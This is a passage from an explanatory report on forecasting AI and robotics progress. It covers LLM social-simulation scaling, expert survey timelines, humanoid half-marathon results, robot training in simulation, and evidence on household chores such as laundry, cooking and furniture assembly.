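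Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found a clearer trend by studying base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. That further training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. As training computation increased across 85 models, predictions improved steadily on an opinion survey, on psychology experiments from Psych-101, and on a study that followed Americans for decades. These results suggest that larger models learn more about how people vary.

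### Forecasts without dates

None of these researchers gives a year in which simulated participants will match real ones. Binz told The Debrief that the current model is "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). His team planned to quadruple the training data and include more people from outside educated, industrialised Western populations.

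Ziems and colleagues forecast accuracy by computing power instead of by year. They estimate that accuracy on one slot-machine experiment would rise from 72% to 90% with about 40 times more computation. In the decades-long study, raising accuracy five percentage points above the best model's 65% would take more than 1,000 times as much computation, and accuracy would level off at about 77%. If we assume, only for illustration, that training computation quadruples every year, the first gain would take less than three years and the second about five.

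Their estimate for opinions in Myanmar shows how much depends on the shape of the curve. They measure the mismatch between real and simulated answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The best average for Myanmar was 0.48. If it falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computation, it reaches zero after 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 such increases:

10^1.92 ≈ 83 times the computation

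The trend can't stay a straight line indefinitely, because the divergence cannot go below zero. Elsewhere, Ziems and colleagues describe losses with a power law, in which the loss shrinks by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in computation and never reaches zero. If the divergence followed a power law with an exponent of 0.25, using 83 times the computation would still leave it at about 0.16.

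The researchers fitted their trends to models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and they ask readers to treat the extrapolations as rough magnitudes. They expect scale alone to bring no improvement in at least a third of the psychology experiments. Fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve with size in four of the five hardest cases. One of these involved choices between risky options, and another involved catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned before when it learns something new. Ziems and colleagues note that language models and people deal with this problem differently.

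## Humanoid running and the forecasts experts made of it

Ziems and colleagues expressed their forecasts in computing power, and most of the cases so far lack a dated expert forecast that a clear result could confirm or refute. Running has both a dated forecast and a clear result. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres. In April 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than any person ever has. The race makes it possible to check the survey on at least this one question.

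### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. They know the technology but have no particular record as forecasters. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 of 1,634 invited researchers took part. All had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey went to half the authors at the same two conferences.

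Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, extended the 2023 survey to six venues and offered each participant $50. About 15% of the people they reached responded. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the invitation went to 19,874 addresses and 10% answered. The 1,580 are the respondents left after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

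The best-known question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group answers a similar question about every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
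| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey the two columns are 56 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Some respondents may also have thought only of physical work when they read the word "occupation".

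The surveys may also miss certain kinds of researcher. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But fewer than 8% of participants had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would surpass people at everything, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the survey.

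The respondents mostly study machine learning, and few are likely to have built a walking robot, which matters more for a question about running. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median date for human-level machines was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, which suggests that a robotics background makes little difference to general forecasts. But Walsh asked about human-level AI, and roboticists might have given quite different answers about legged robots.

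### How the answers become a date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability against time. Half receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years until each is reached. The other half receive three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability at each. A perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve either way.

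Respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, those asked for years put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years ahead, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The 2016 survey showed a similar effect on every question about dates, so its forecast for running also combines two sets of answers that disagree.

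The analysts then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They average the curves and find the year in which the average crosses 50%. This year is the median of the combined forecast, which need not equal the median of the individual dates. In this invented example, three researchers estimate the chance that a task will be feasible:

| Researcher | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
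|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 28% | 53% | 73% |

Researcher A's 50% date is five years away, B's is about eight, and C's is more than twenty. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% after a little over nine years. C's doubts push the combined date past B's, but by much less than if the three dates were averaged.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that an event may never happen. When participants in the 2023 survey answered "never", the analysts entered 100 million years.

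### Running, laundry and LEGO

Besides the general questions, the surveys list specific milestones. Three of those carried over from the 2016 survey require a robot to do physical work:

- beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets, using a bipedal robot body
- fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store
- assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, using robotics hardware that was not specially built for the purpose

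Respondents estimate when each task will be feasible. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

The table gives the 2016 forecasts, counted from the middle of that year. In the 2023 survey, all three tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. The last column shows which way each task's 50% date moved between 2022 and 2023.

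| Task | Years to a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Date | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Late 2024 | Later |
| Win a 5 km race | 11.8 | Early 2028 | Earlier |

Individual researchers disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists answers from 2016 by groups of 17 people. The median respondent gave laundry folding a 50% chance within five years, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. For LEGO, the median was 30% within five years, and answers ranged from 1% to 90%. A single date such as "late 2024" therefore doesn't show how much respondents disagreed.

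The researchers had also become more cautious about particular tasks. Grace and colleagues compared the later surveys with the 2016 survey on 18 tasks and found later dates for 15 of them. Adding venues in 2023 doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison for running. Participants from the two original conferences and those who had published only at the added venues gave dates for the race that differed by about a month.

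### The Beijing half-marathons

The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (Beijing E-Town), a development agency, held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), only six of the 21 robots finished, and many fell or spun out of control. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, which many amateur runners could beat.

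More than 100 robots entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. About 40% of them navigated the course autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record*, 2026). A remote-controlled robot from Honor, a Chinese phone maker, finished first, but the organisers' scoring favoured autonomous navigation, so the title went to Lightning, an autonomous Honor robot that finished about two minutes later. Two more autonomous Honor robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, so the winning time is unlikely to have been a fluke or a timing error.

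A half-marathon is 21,097.5 metres, and Lightning's time of 50:26 is 3,026 seconds:

21,097.5 / 3,026 = 6.97 metres per second

At that speed it would cover 5,000 metres in 717 seconds, or 11 minutes and 57 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for other runners.

| Runner | Half-marathon | Metres per second | 5 km at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 winner | 2:40:42 | 2.19 | 38:05 |
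| Zhao Haijie, fastest man in Beijing, 2026 | 1:07:47 | 5.19 | 16:04 |
| Jacob Kiplimo, human world record | 57:20 | 6.13 | 13:35 |
| Lightning, autonomous | 50:26 | 6.97 | 11:57 |
| Honor's remote-controlled robot | 48:19 | 7.28 | 11:27 |

People run 5 kilometres at a faster pace than a half-marathon, so the right comparison for the survey question is a time from a 5-kilometre race, not Kiplimo's 13:35. Joshua Cheptegei ran 5,000 metres on a track in 12:35 in 2020, and Berihu Aregawi ran 5 kilometres on the road in 12:49 in 2021. Lightning's average 5-kilometre time over the half-marathon, more than four times the distance, was 38 seconds faster than Cheptegei's time and 52 seconds faster than Aregawi's.

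### Whether the forecast came true, and how early

The race did not match the survey question exactly. It was longer than the question specified, which makes the robot's speed more impressive. The robots had their own lane, so Lightning did not have to avoid other runners as it would in an ordinary street race. The world's fastest runners did not take part, so the comparison with them relies on times from other courses.

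The help Lightning received is a more serious problem. It hit a barricade near the end and fell, and Scientific American (2026) reported that its handlers had to set it upright, so it did not complete the course alone. But the official time includes the fall, and the survey question mentions only a bipedal body and victory over the fastest runners. The question doesn't explicitly require autonomy, so even the remote-controlled robot might qualify. Most readers of the question would probably have expected a robot that steered itself, as Lightning did.

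The milestone had probably been reached by April 2026. The survey required only that a leading laboratory could win such a race after less than a year's work, and a company whose robot can average 6.97 metres per second over a half-marathon could very probably do so. That was about two years before the forecast's 50% date of early 2028. The gap could be closer to three years, because a robot that raced in April 2026 may already have been within a year's work in the spring of 2025, when the best public time was still 2:40:42.

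Two years is a small error for a forecast of nearly twelve. It isn't clear that it is an error at all, since a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance by 2028 expects that it may well happen sooner. To judge such forecasts, one needs many of them and a rule for scoring each. The Brier score is a common one:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The combined forecast in the 2016 survey reached 50% for the race almost twelve years out, so it was below 50% at ten years. Its score for the race is therefore somewhat worse than 0.25.

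The researchers' forecasts for the other two tasks look less accurate. The groups of 17 gave medians of 80% for laundry and 60% for LEGO within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Robots can fold clothes, but they are still slow and unreliable in ordinary homes. If neither task is yet feasible to the survey's standard, the forecasts score 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. This conclusion is less certain than the one about running, because no public contest has compared robots with shop assistants at folding clothes, and a laboratory might be within a year of success without outsiders knowing.

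The researchers' most informative mistake was to expect laundry first, LEGO second and the race last. The race is the only one of the three with a clear public success. It may have sounded harder because a robot had to beat the fastest runners on Earth but only match an average shop employee. For a machine, the kind of task seems to have mattered more than how exceptional a person must be to do it. The respondents may have begun to correct this mistake by 2023, when their date for the race moved earlier and their dates for laundry and LEGO moved later.

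### Why the gain of 2025 to 2026 can't repeat itself

The winning speed rose from 2.19 to 6.97 metres per second in one year, a factor of 3.19. If that growth were exponential, the speed would double about every seven months. The projections below extend the gain by one more year, to April 2027, in three ways.

| What continues | Winning time in 2027 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed multiplies by 3.19 again | 15:50 | 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) |
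| Speed rises by 4.78 m/s again | 29:55 | 11.8 m/s (42 km/h) |
| Time falls by 1:50:16 again | 59:50 before the start | Impossible |

Extending a straight line through the finishing times can be misleading. In the last row, it puts the winner's finish almost an hour before the start of the race. Even the middle row would require a robot to run for half an hour at close to Usain Bolt's top speed.

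The first projection would run into mechanical limits as well. Lightning's legs are about 90 centimetres long. At four steps a second, an assumed but plausible rate, it would need steps of 1.7 metres to run at 6.97 metres per second. To run at 22.2 metres per second, it would need steps of 5.6 metres, about six times the length of its legs. The robot could take quicker steps, but its motors would have to reverse the direction of each leg more often and with more force.

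Air resistance also rises steeply. The power needed to overcome it is

P = ½ · ρ · C · A · v³

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), C is a drag coefficient that depends on the body's shape, A is the frontal area and v is the speed. With C · A at 0.5 square metres, roughly right for an upright runner, a robot needs about 100 watts at 6.97 metres per second and about 3,300 watts at 22.2. Its speed has gone up 3.19 times and the power 32 times, before it spends anything on moving its legs.

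Much of the improvement between the two races could also happen only once. Many robots in 2025 had trouble finishing at all, and a robot that stops falling over improves its time without running any faster. Once robots finish reliably, their designers have to find speed in better motors, cooling and batteries. Human runners are already close to a physical limit, and their records improve by small amounts. Physics World (2026) compared Lightning's run with Sabastian Sawe's marathon in London a week later, the first official one in under two hours. Sawe's 1:59:30 took about 1% off the previous record of 2:00:35, while the robots' winning time had fallen by 69% between the two races.

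Robot running will therefore probably follow an S-shaped curve, but the measurements can't yet show where the curve will flatten. Between the two half-marathons, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025, a robot from the Chinese company Unitree won the 1,500 metres in about 6 minutes and 34 seconds, or 3.80 metres per second. For that date, four months after the first half-marathon, linear growth would have given 3.78 metres per second and exponential growth 3.22. The result is very close to the linear figure, but it can't be used to choose between the curves because it comes from a different robot over a fourteenth of the distance, where a faster pace is easier to sustain.

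### Speed and human-likeness

Lightning runs too fast to be mistaken for a person. To pass for a good club runner, a robot would have to run more slowly, appear to tire in the later kilometres, and move like a person. Honor modelled Lightning's long legs on those of elite athletes, but it did so to make the robot fast.

People are very sensitive to how others move. In the 1970s, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson fixed lights to the main joints of volunteers and filmed them in the dark. A still frame looked like a random scatter of dots, but once the dots moved, viewers recognised a walking person almost at once. Researchers could test a running robot fairly in a similar way, by transferring the recorded movements of robots and people onto identical figures. Judges would have to tell them apart by motion alone, without clues from metal, skin or clothing. A robot would pass if the judges did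 no better than chance.

An experiment at the Italian Institute of Technology tested a much smaller piece of behaviour, the timing of a button press. Ciardo and colleagues, who reported it in *Science Robotics* in 2022, called it a nonverbal Turing test. In each pair of volunteers, one sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and shared a reaction task with it, in which each pressed a button in response to certain signals. In some parts of the experiment, the other volunteer controlled the robot's button presses from another room, and in others a computer program did. The person beside the robot had to say whether a human or a program was controlling it.

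The program varied its reaction times within the range normal for people, but it did not reproduce the human distribution, in which times bunch together at the fast end with a long tail of slow responses. The volunteers recognised when a person controlled the robot more often than chance would explain, but they could not reliably tell when the program controlled it, so the program passed.

The result shows that a system can meet one part of the definition of behavioural realism without meeting the other. The program deceived the people sitting next to it, but a statistician with a list of its reaction times could have detected that their distribution was not human. The result also fits Harel and Marron's observation that variety is one of the differences between people and machines, since modest variation was enough to make the robot's timing ambiguous.

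This result is not good evidence about running. The volunteers could see that iCub was a robot and had to judge only whether a person or a program controlled its button presses, and the only clue in each press was its timing. Someone watching a runner can see dozens of joint angles change together many times a second. Gait also depends on the mechanics of the body, so a robot whose weight is distributed differently from a person's may need a different gait to stay upright. A programmer can safely add a random delay to a button press, but random variation in a runner's foot placement might cause a fall.

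### Why simulation works for running

Developers usually train a walking or running robot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program called a policy receives the robot's joint positions, tilt and speed many times a second and sends commands to the motors. It earns points when the robot moves forward at the right speed and loses them when the robot falls, wastes energy or jerks its joints. At first the robot falls immediately. Over a huge number of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring actions more likely.

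A real robot would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn this way. In a simulator, falls do no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. In one hour, 4,000 simulated robots running at normal speed gain 4,000 hours of experience, which would take a single machine more than five months. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used this method to train a four-legged robot on a single graphics processor. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on the real machine.

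No simulator matches reality exactly, so a policy trained in one may come to depend on details that are wrong. Developers counter this by varying the details from one attempt to the next, which is called domain randomisation. The floor may be slippery in one attempt and rough in another, the robot may be heavier than its specification, and its motors may respond late. A policy that copes with all these variations is likely to cope with real conditions, which are effectively another variation. Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2024 that a full-sized humanoid trained entirely in simulation could walk outdoors without further training.

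Running is well suited to training in simulation. The robot touches the world mainly through its feet, so the simulator has few contacts to calculate, and these are simple because the ground is hard and doesn't move. A program can easily score success by measuring speed and detecting falls. The policy can also correct a bad step with the next one, so small errors need not accumulate. Simulation helps less with hand movements because fingers make many small, shifting contacts with objects that may bend or slip.

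The same method can make movement more human if developers change what earns points. In a 2018 system called DeepMimic, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues rewarded a simulated character both for completing a task and for staying close to a recording of a person:

reward = w₁ · (similarity to the recording) + w₂ · (success at the task)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance. A team that wants to win races has good reason to make w₁ small once the human style slows the robot down. Faster robots may therefore run less like people unless someone trains them to keep the human style.

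Robots learned to keep their balance at speed by training in simulation, but they also needed stronger motors and a way to keep them from overheating. Honor's engineers cooled Lightning with a circulating-liquid system that uses technology adapted from the company's phones. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the result owes more to Chinese hardware manufacturing than to any major scientific advance. If he is right, the survey's respondents would have had difficulty foreseeing it, because the improvement came partly from factories that build phones and motors, which are outside their field. Fern also doubts that a fast half-marathon is much evidence that a robot can do profitable work, most of which requires hands.

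## Household chores done by robots

Robots can't be measured against world records in housework, as they can in running. Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at Nvidia, proposed judging them by the results of their work. In his "physical Turing test", a robot passes if "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task", as humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026) quotes him from a conference in Paris.

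### The physical Turing test

Fan introduced the idea in a May 2025 talk, which Glasp's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025) summarises. In his thought experiment, which Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks* also recounts, a party leaves a home in a mess. The owner later returns to find it clean and dinner ready, and can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work.

The summary of the 2025 talk gives no date for passing the test. By July 2026, Fan expected a pass "within 2–3 years", or between July 2028 and July 2029, according to the programme note for his keynote in Paris, RAISE Summit's *Robotics* (2026). He argues that robotics is following the path of language models, but with models that learn from video instead of text. Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers, so he also has a commercial reason for optimism.

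The owner in Fan's story sees only the result, not the robot's body, pace or false starts, so a machine that takes five times as long as a person could pass if the owner is out all day. The owner has to judge from traces such as a fork still in the sink, water on the leaves of a plant, or towels folded more evenly than people usually fold them.

Fan's wording doesn't specify the judges, the chores or the passing score. A three-party version of the test could specify them. A person and a robot would each clean one of two identical flats, and a judge would inspect both and try to pick the one the person cleaned. A judge who guessed would again be right 50% of the time. The rules would have to exclude teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, because a person would then be doing the task.

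### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

To judge whether Fan's date is plausible, one needs to know which chores robots can already do. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed this for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They picked 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation, and wrote a definition for each. They then looked for the best robot at each task, whatever its shape, and considered four measures:

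- reliability, meaning how often the robot succeeds and how it fails
- speed relative to a person
- cost, including any limits on how and where the robot can operate
- transfer, which is success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data

From this evidence they assigned each task to one of five levels.

| Level | What robots have shown | Household tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
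| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cook simple meals | Assemble IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Water plants, clean a kitchen, take out the trash | Connect cables inside a PC, insert small objects precisely |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required skills, in controlled settings | Fold basic laundry, tidy a bedroom | Sort packages on a conveyor belt |
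| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area | None | Carry a person through a building, deliver food |
| Production deployment | Proven commercial value | None | Pick varied items in a warehouse, inspect sites underwater |

The definitions work like the resolution criteria of a forecasting question. A laundry robot may take up to ten times as long as an average person, but an average person must find the folding satisfactory. A cooking robot must make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Rivière and Denain found more demonstrations of robots cooking than of robots assembling furniture, but they put both tasks at the lowest level, partly because their definition of cooking requires more. With an easier definition, they might have put cooking one level higher for the same robots.

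The assessment gives no dates, but it helps forecasters by identifying what is holding each task back. For most household tasks, that is transfer, the ability to apply a skill to unfamiliar objects and surroundings. A factory can arrange its workspace around a robot, but a home robot has to cope when its owner buys new pans or moves the sofa. Rivière and Denain consider speed less of a problem. They found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work for 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours, nearly a full working day, while one working at a tenth of human speed does only two hours' worth.

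Much of the evidence came from companies' own videos and claims, which are likely to show robots at their best. The method also makes household robots as a group look more capable than any one of them, since the best laundry results came from Physical Intelligence and DYNA Robotics, and the most complete dishwasher demonstration came from Figure. A household that wants both chores done would need one robot with all of these skills, or several robots.

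### Laundry

Physical Intelligence is an American start-up that develops robot foundation models, which learn from broad data before their developers adapt them to particular tasks. DYNA also trains robots to fold. Rivière and Denain report these results:

| Company | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% success |
| Physical Intelligence | Harder items, such as jeans | 75% success |
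| DYNA | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% success, with no human help |
| DYNA | More than 200,000 towels in three months | 99% passed the quality check |

The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because some items are harder to fold than others. Napkins are flat, four-cornered and alike, while a pair of jeans can land on the table in many different shapes. DYNA's commercial work was limited to towels and napkins for business customers, which are among the easier items to fold. Physical Intelligence's robots also folded shirts, but a person had to button the shirts first.

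For a household, the lower success rates soon add up. Suppose that a load contains 20 T-shirts and pairs of shorts and ten pairs of jeans. At Physical Intelligence's rates, the robot would fold about 19 of the first group and seven or eight of the second, and leave three or four items for the owner. It would get through the entire load without a mistake only 2% of the time:

0.95²⁰ × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

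A robot that folds each napkin correctly 99.4% of the time has an 83% chance of folding all 30 correctly. The owner of the jeans might still be content if four of thirty pairs need refolding, since that is much less work than folding all thirty.

The speeds vary as much as the success rates. Physical Intelligence's and Figure's robots took about five times as long as a person on simple items such as towels. Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long on jeans and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt, which is outside the limit in Epoch's definition. DYNA's robot folded napkins at roughly 60% of human speed. That figure needs some caution, because the robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, which implies that a person would take about a minute per napkin. Either the fold was elaborate or the robot did not fold for the whole day.

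Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to handle laundry at the speed of a shop employee by about 2022. Even 60% of human speed on napkins falls short of that standard.

Both companies have tested their robots with new items and in new places. Physical Intelligence's model π0.6 folded 50 items it had not seen before, in an unfamiliar home. DYNA's robots have folded in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall, and have handled garments that were not in their training data. But the items in these tests seem to have been new examples of familiar types of clothing, so the tests don't show whether a robot that has learned to fold T-shirts, for example, could also fold a dressing gown.

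In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described a trial in which its partner Weave Robotics put a laundry robot controlled by π0.6 to work at Sea Breeze Cleaners. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot ran autonomously 92% of the time. This is a share of working time, so it can't be compared with the 95% of T-shirts that a robot folded correctly. If a person controls the robot for the other 8%, that is almost five minutes of every hour. A laundry can pay one person to look after a dozen such robots, but a family with one robot would have to provide those minutes itself or let a stranger control the robot remotely.

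### Cooking and furniture

Rivière and Denain found robots with separate cooking skills, but none that combined them. Professional chefs use a system called Zippy, which fries meat at roughly 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients. Other robots have made an omelette, cooked shrimp in a pan and assembled a peanut butter sandwich, though the sandwich took 2.5 times as long as a person needs. They found no robot, apart from specialised kitchen appliances, that had made pasta or a salad, and none that had used the skills from one recipe to learn another from a few demonstrations.

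Mistakes also have worse consequences in cooking than in laundry. A badly folded shirt can be refolded later, but pasta keeps cooking while the robot looks for the colander. Some cooking mistakes are dangerous as well as irreversible, which may be why the first home robots on sale come with cooking disabled.

Furniture assembly was even less advanced. The task in the assessment is to build something like IKEA's Nordkisa dressing table, without having trained on that model, in at most four times as long as an average person needs. The closest attempt was by a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, which held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drove all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles so that the robot could grip it.

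In both cases, forecasters have no success rate to extrapolate from because robots can do only parts of the task. Forecasters have to guess how long the missing parts will take to develop and whether all the parts will work together. Once robots can do a whole task 60% of the time, forecasters can measure whether that rate rises to 70% the next year.

### Holson's challenge

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson put on a silver bodysuit, filmed himself doing chores, and challenged robot makers to match him. The contest, which he called the Humanoid Olympic Games, had five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. He chose tasks that he predicted would force developers beyond their existing methods.

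He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks in the first month or two and silver and gold ones over the next six months. He thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. In December 2025, about three months after the start, Physical Intelligence published its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

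| Event | What the robots did | Gold task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Went through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | |
| Laundry | Turned a sock inside out (silver), folded an inside-out T-shirt (bronze) | Turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up |
| Tools | Used a key (gold), made a peanut butter sandwich (silver), cleaned a window (bronze) | |
| Fingertips | Picked up mock dog mess with a bag (silver) | Peel an orange by hand |
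| Wet work | Washed a greasy pan (gold), cleaned peanut butter off its own fingers (silver), wiped a counter (bronze) | |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 tasks. The table lists ten. The eleventh may be an orange that the robot peeled with a tool, which the company did not count because it broke the rules. The dress shirt task was physically impossible because the robot's gripper did not fit inside the sleeve.

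Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that nearly all the tasks had been completed about 15 months sooner than he expected. His estimate for the hardest tasks was about six times too long, though he was closer on the bronze tasks. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying he had assumed that several tasks needed a sense of touch or hands with many fingers. Physical Intelligence completed them with cameras and simple pincers. The winning robots were not humanoids, and some were fixed in place.

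The company had fine-tuned its latest model on new data for each task, usually less than nine hours of it. Across the tasks the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through on average. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts must have got about 42% of the way:

0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 42% ≈ 72%

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model trained on images and text but not on robot data. It never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. This suggests that most of the ability came from the earlier training on many other robot tasks, because a few hours of practice were not enough without it.

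The contest required an uncut video but not a success rate. That was reasonable for an open challenge, but it means a medal shows only that a robot has succeeded once. Holson warned that the robots might fail with a different sock, on another table or under different lighting. He thinks each step towards more general ability takes about ten times as much data.

### Why a first success comes years before a reliable robot

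Errors accumulate over the steps of a chore as they do over the turns of a conversation. A robot that completes each of n independent steps with probability p completes the whole chore with probability

pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a ten-step chore 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the chore about 90% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the owner asks for the chore once a day.

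| Success per step | Ten-step chore completed | Failed chores in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 238 |
| 95% | 60% | 146 |
| 99% | 90% | 35 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 4 |

A robot in the first row is useless in a home, but its developers have an 88% chance of filming at least one complete run in five attempts. To reach the last row, where the owner finds a spoiled chore about once every three months, they would have to cut the failure rate per step from 10% to 0.1%. That would take between six and seven years if they halved the rate every year, a pace chosen only for illustration.

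This wait can be shorter if the robot notices its mistakes. If it succeeds at 95% of steps and can retry a failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the ten-step chore 98% of the time. A robot can pick up a dropped towel and try again, but it can't undo breaking an egg, which helps to explain why laundry is ahead of cooking. Errors may also be less independent than the formula assumes. For example, a robot confused by the lighting in one kitchen might fail there every day but never fail in the kitchen next door.

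Holson used to think that home robot products were at least 15 years away. After the contest he said at least six, which means 2032 or later. He compares them with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on public roads in 2009, although he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

Working like a human is a different requirement from working reliably. In the three-party version of Fan's test, suppose that the person never fails, that the judge can always recognise a chore the robot has spoiled, and that the robot's successes look exactly like the person's. The judge then has to guess only when the robot succeeds, so the robot's win rate is half its success rate. With a 95% success rate per step, the robot would win 30% of the time on the ten-step chore, which is the figure in Turing's 1950 forecast. With 99% per step, it would win 45% of the time. In a study with 50 pairs of flats, only the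 30% win rate would be significantly below chance, so only the robot with the 45% win rate would pass by Jones and Bergen's criterion.

This calculation favours the robot, because even a perfectly completed chore may look machine-made, with every towel folded to the same width or all the mug handles at one angle. Developers could add some human untidiness, but few customers would pay for it. A robot could therefore be reliable enough to sell and still fail Fan's test. With towels, a robot might first learn to fold them as a person does while still being too slow or too expensive for anyone to want it.

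Fan's date of 2028 or 2029 and Holson's of 2032 or later are compatible because they concern different events. Fan's forecast might require only that one team succeed in a few homes on a limited set of chores. Holson knew the field well and still expected a demonstration much later than it came, which is a reason to take such a forecast seriously. However, if Fan's test means any chore in any home, including the dinner, the robot would need the transfer and reliability that Holson expects to take longest. The results so far give little support for that happening before 2030.

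### New models and the first home robots

Transfer improved during 2026. In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported that a single model did as well on several tasks as the company's earlier models had after special training for each. It also reported that the model could follow instructions in unfamiliar surroundings, including instructions for multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. Two months earlier, Rivière and Denain had listed new appliances among the unsolved problems of transfer.

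Physical Intelligence also ran π0.7 on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The arms folded T-shirts with 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company says this matches experienced operators controlling the same arms for the first time. The transfer from one robot to another is impressive, but it doesn't mean the model folds as well as a person, because an operator controlling unfamiliar arms remotely is much clumsier than the same operator folding by hand.

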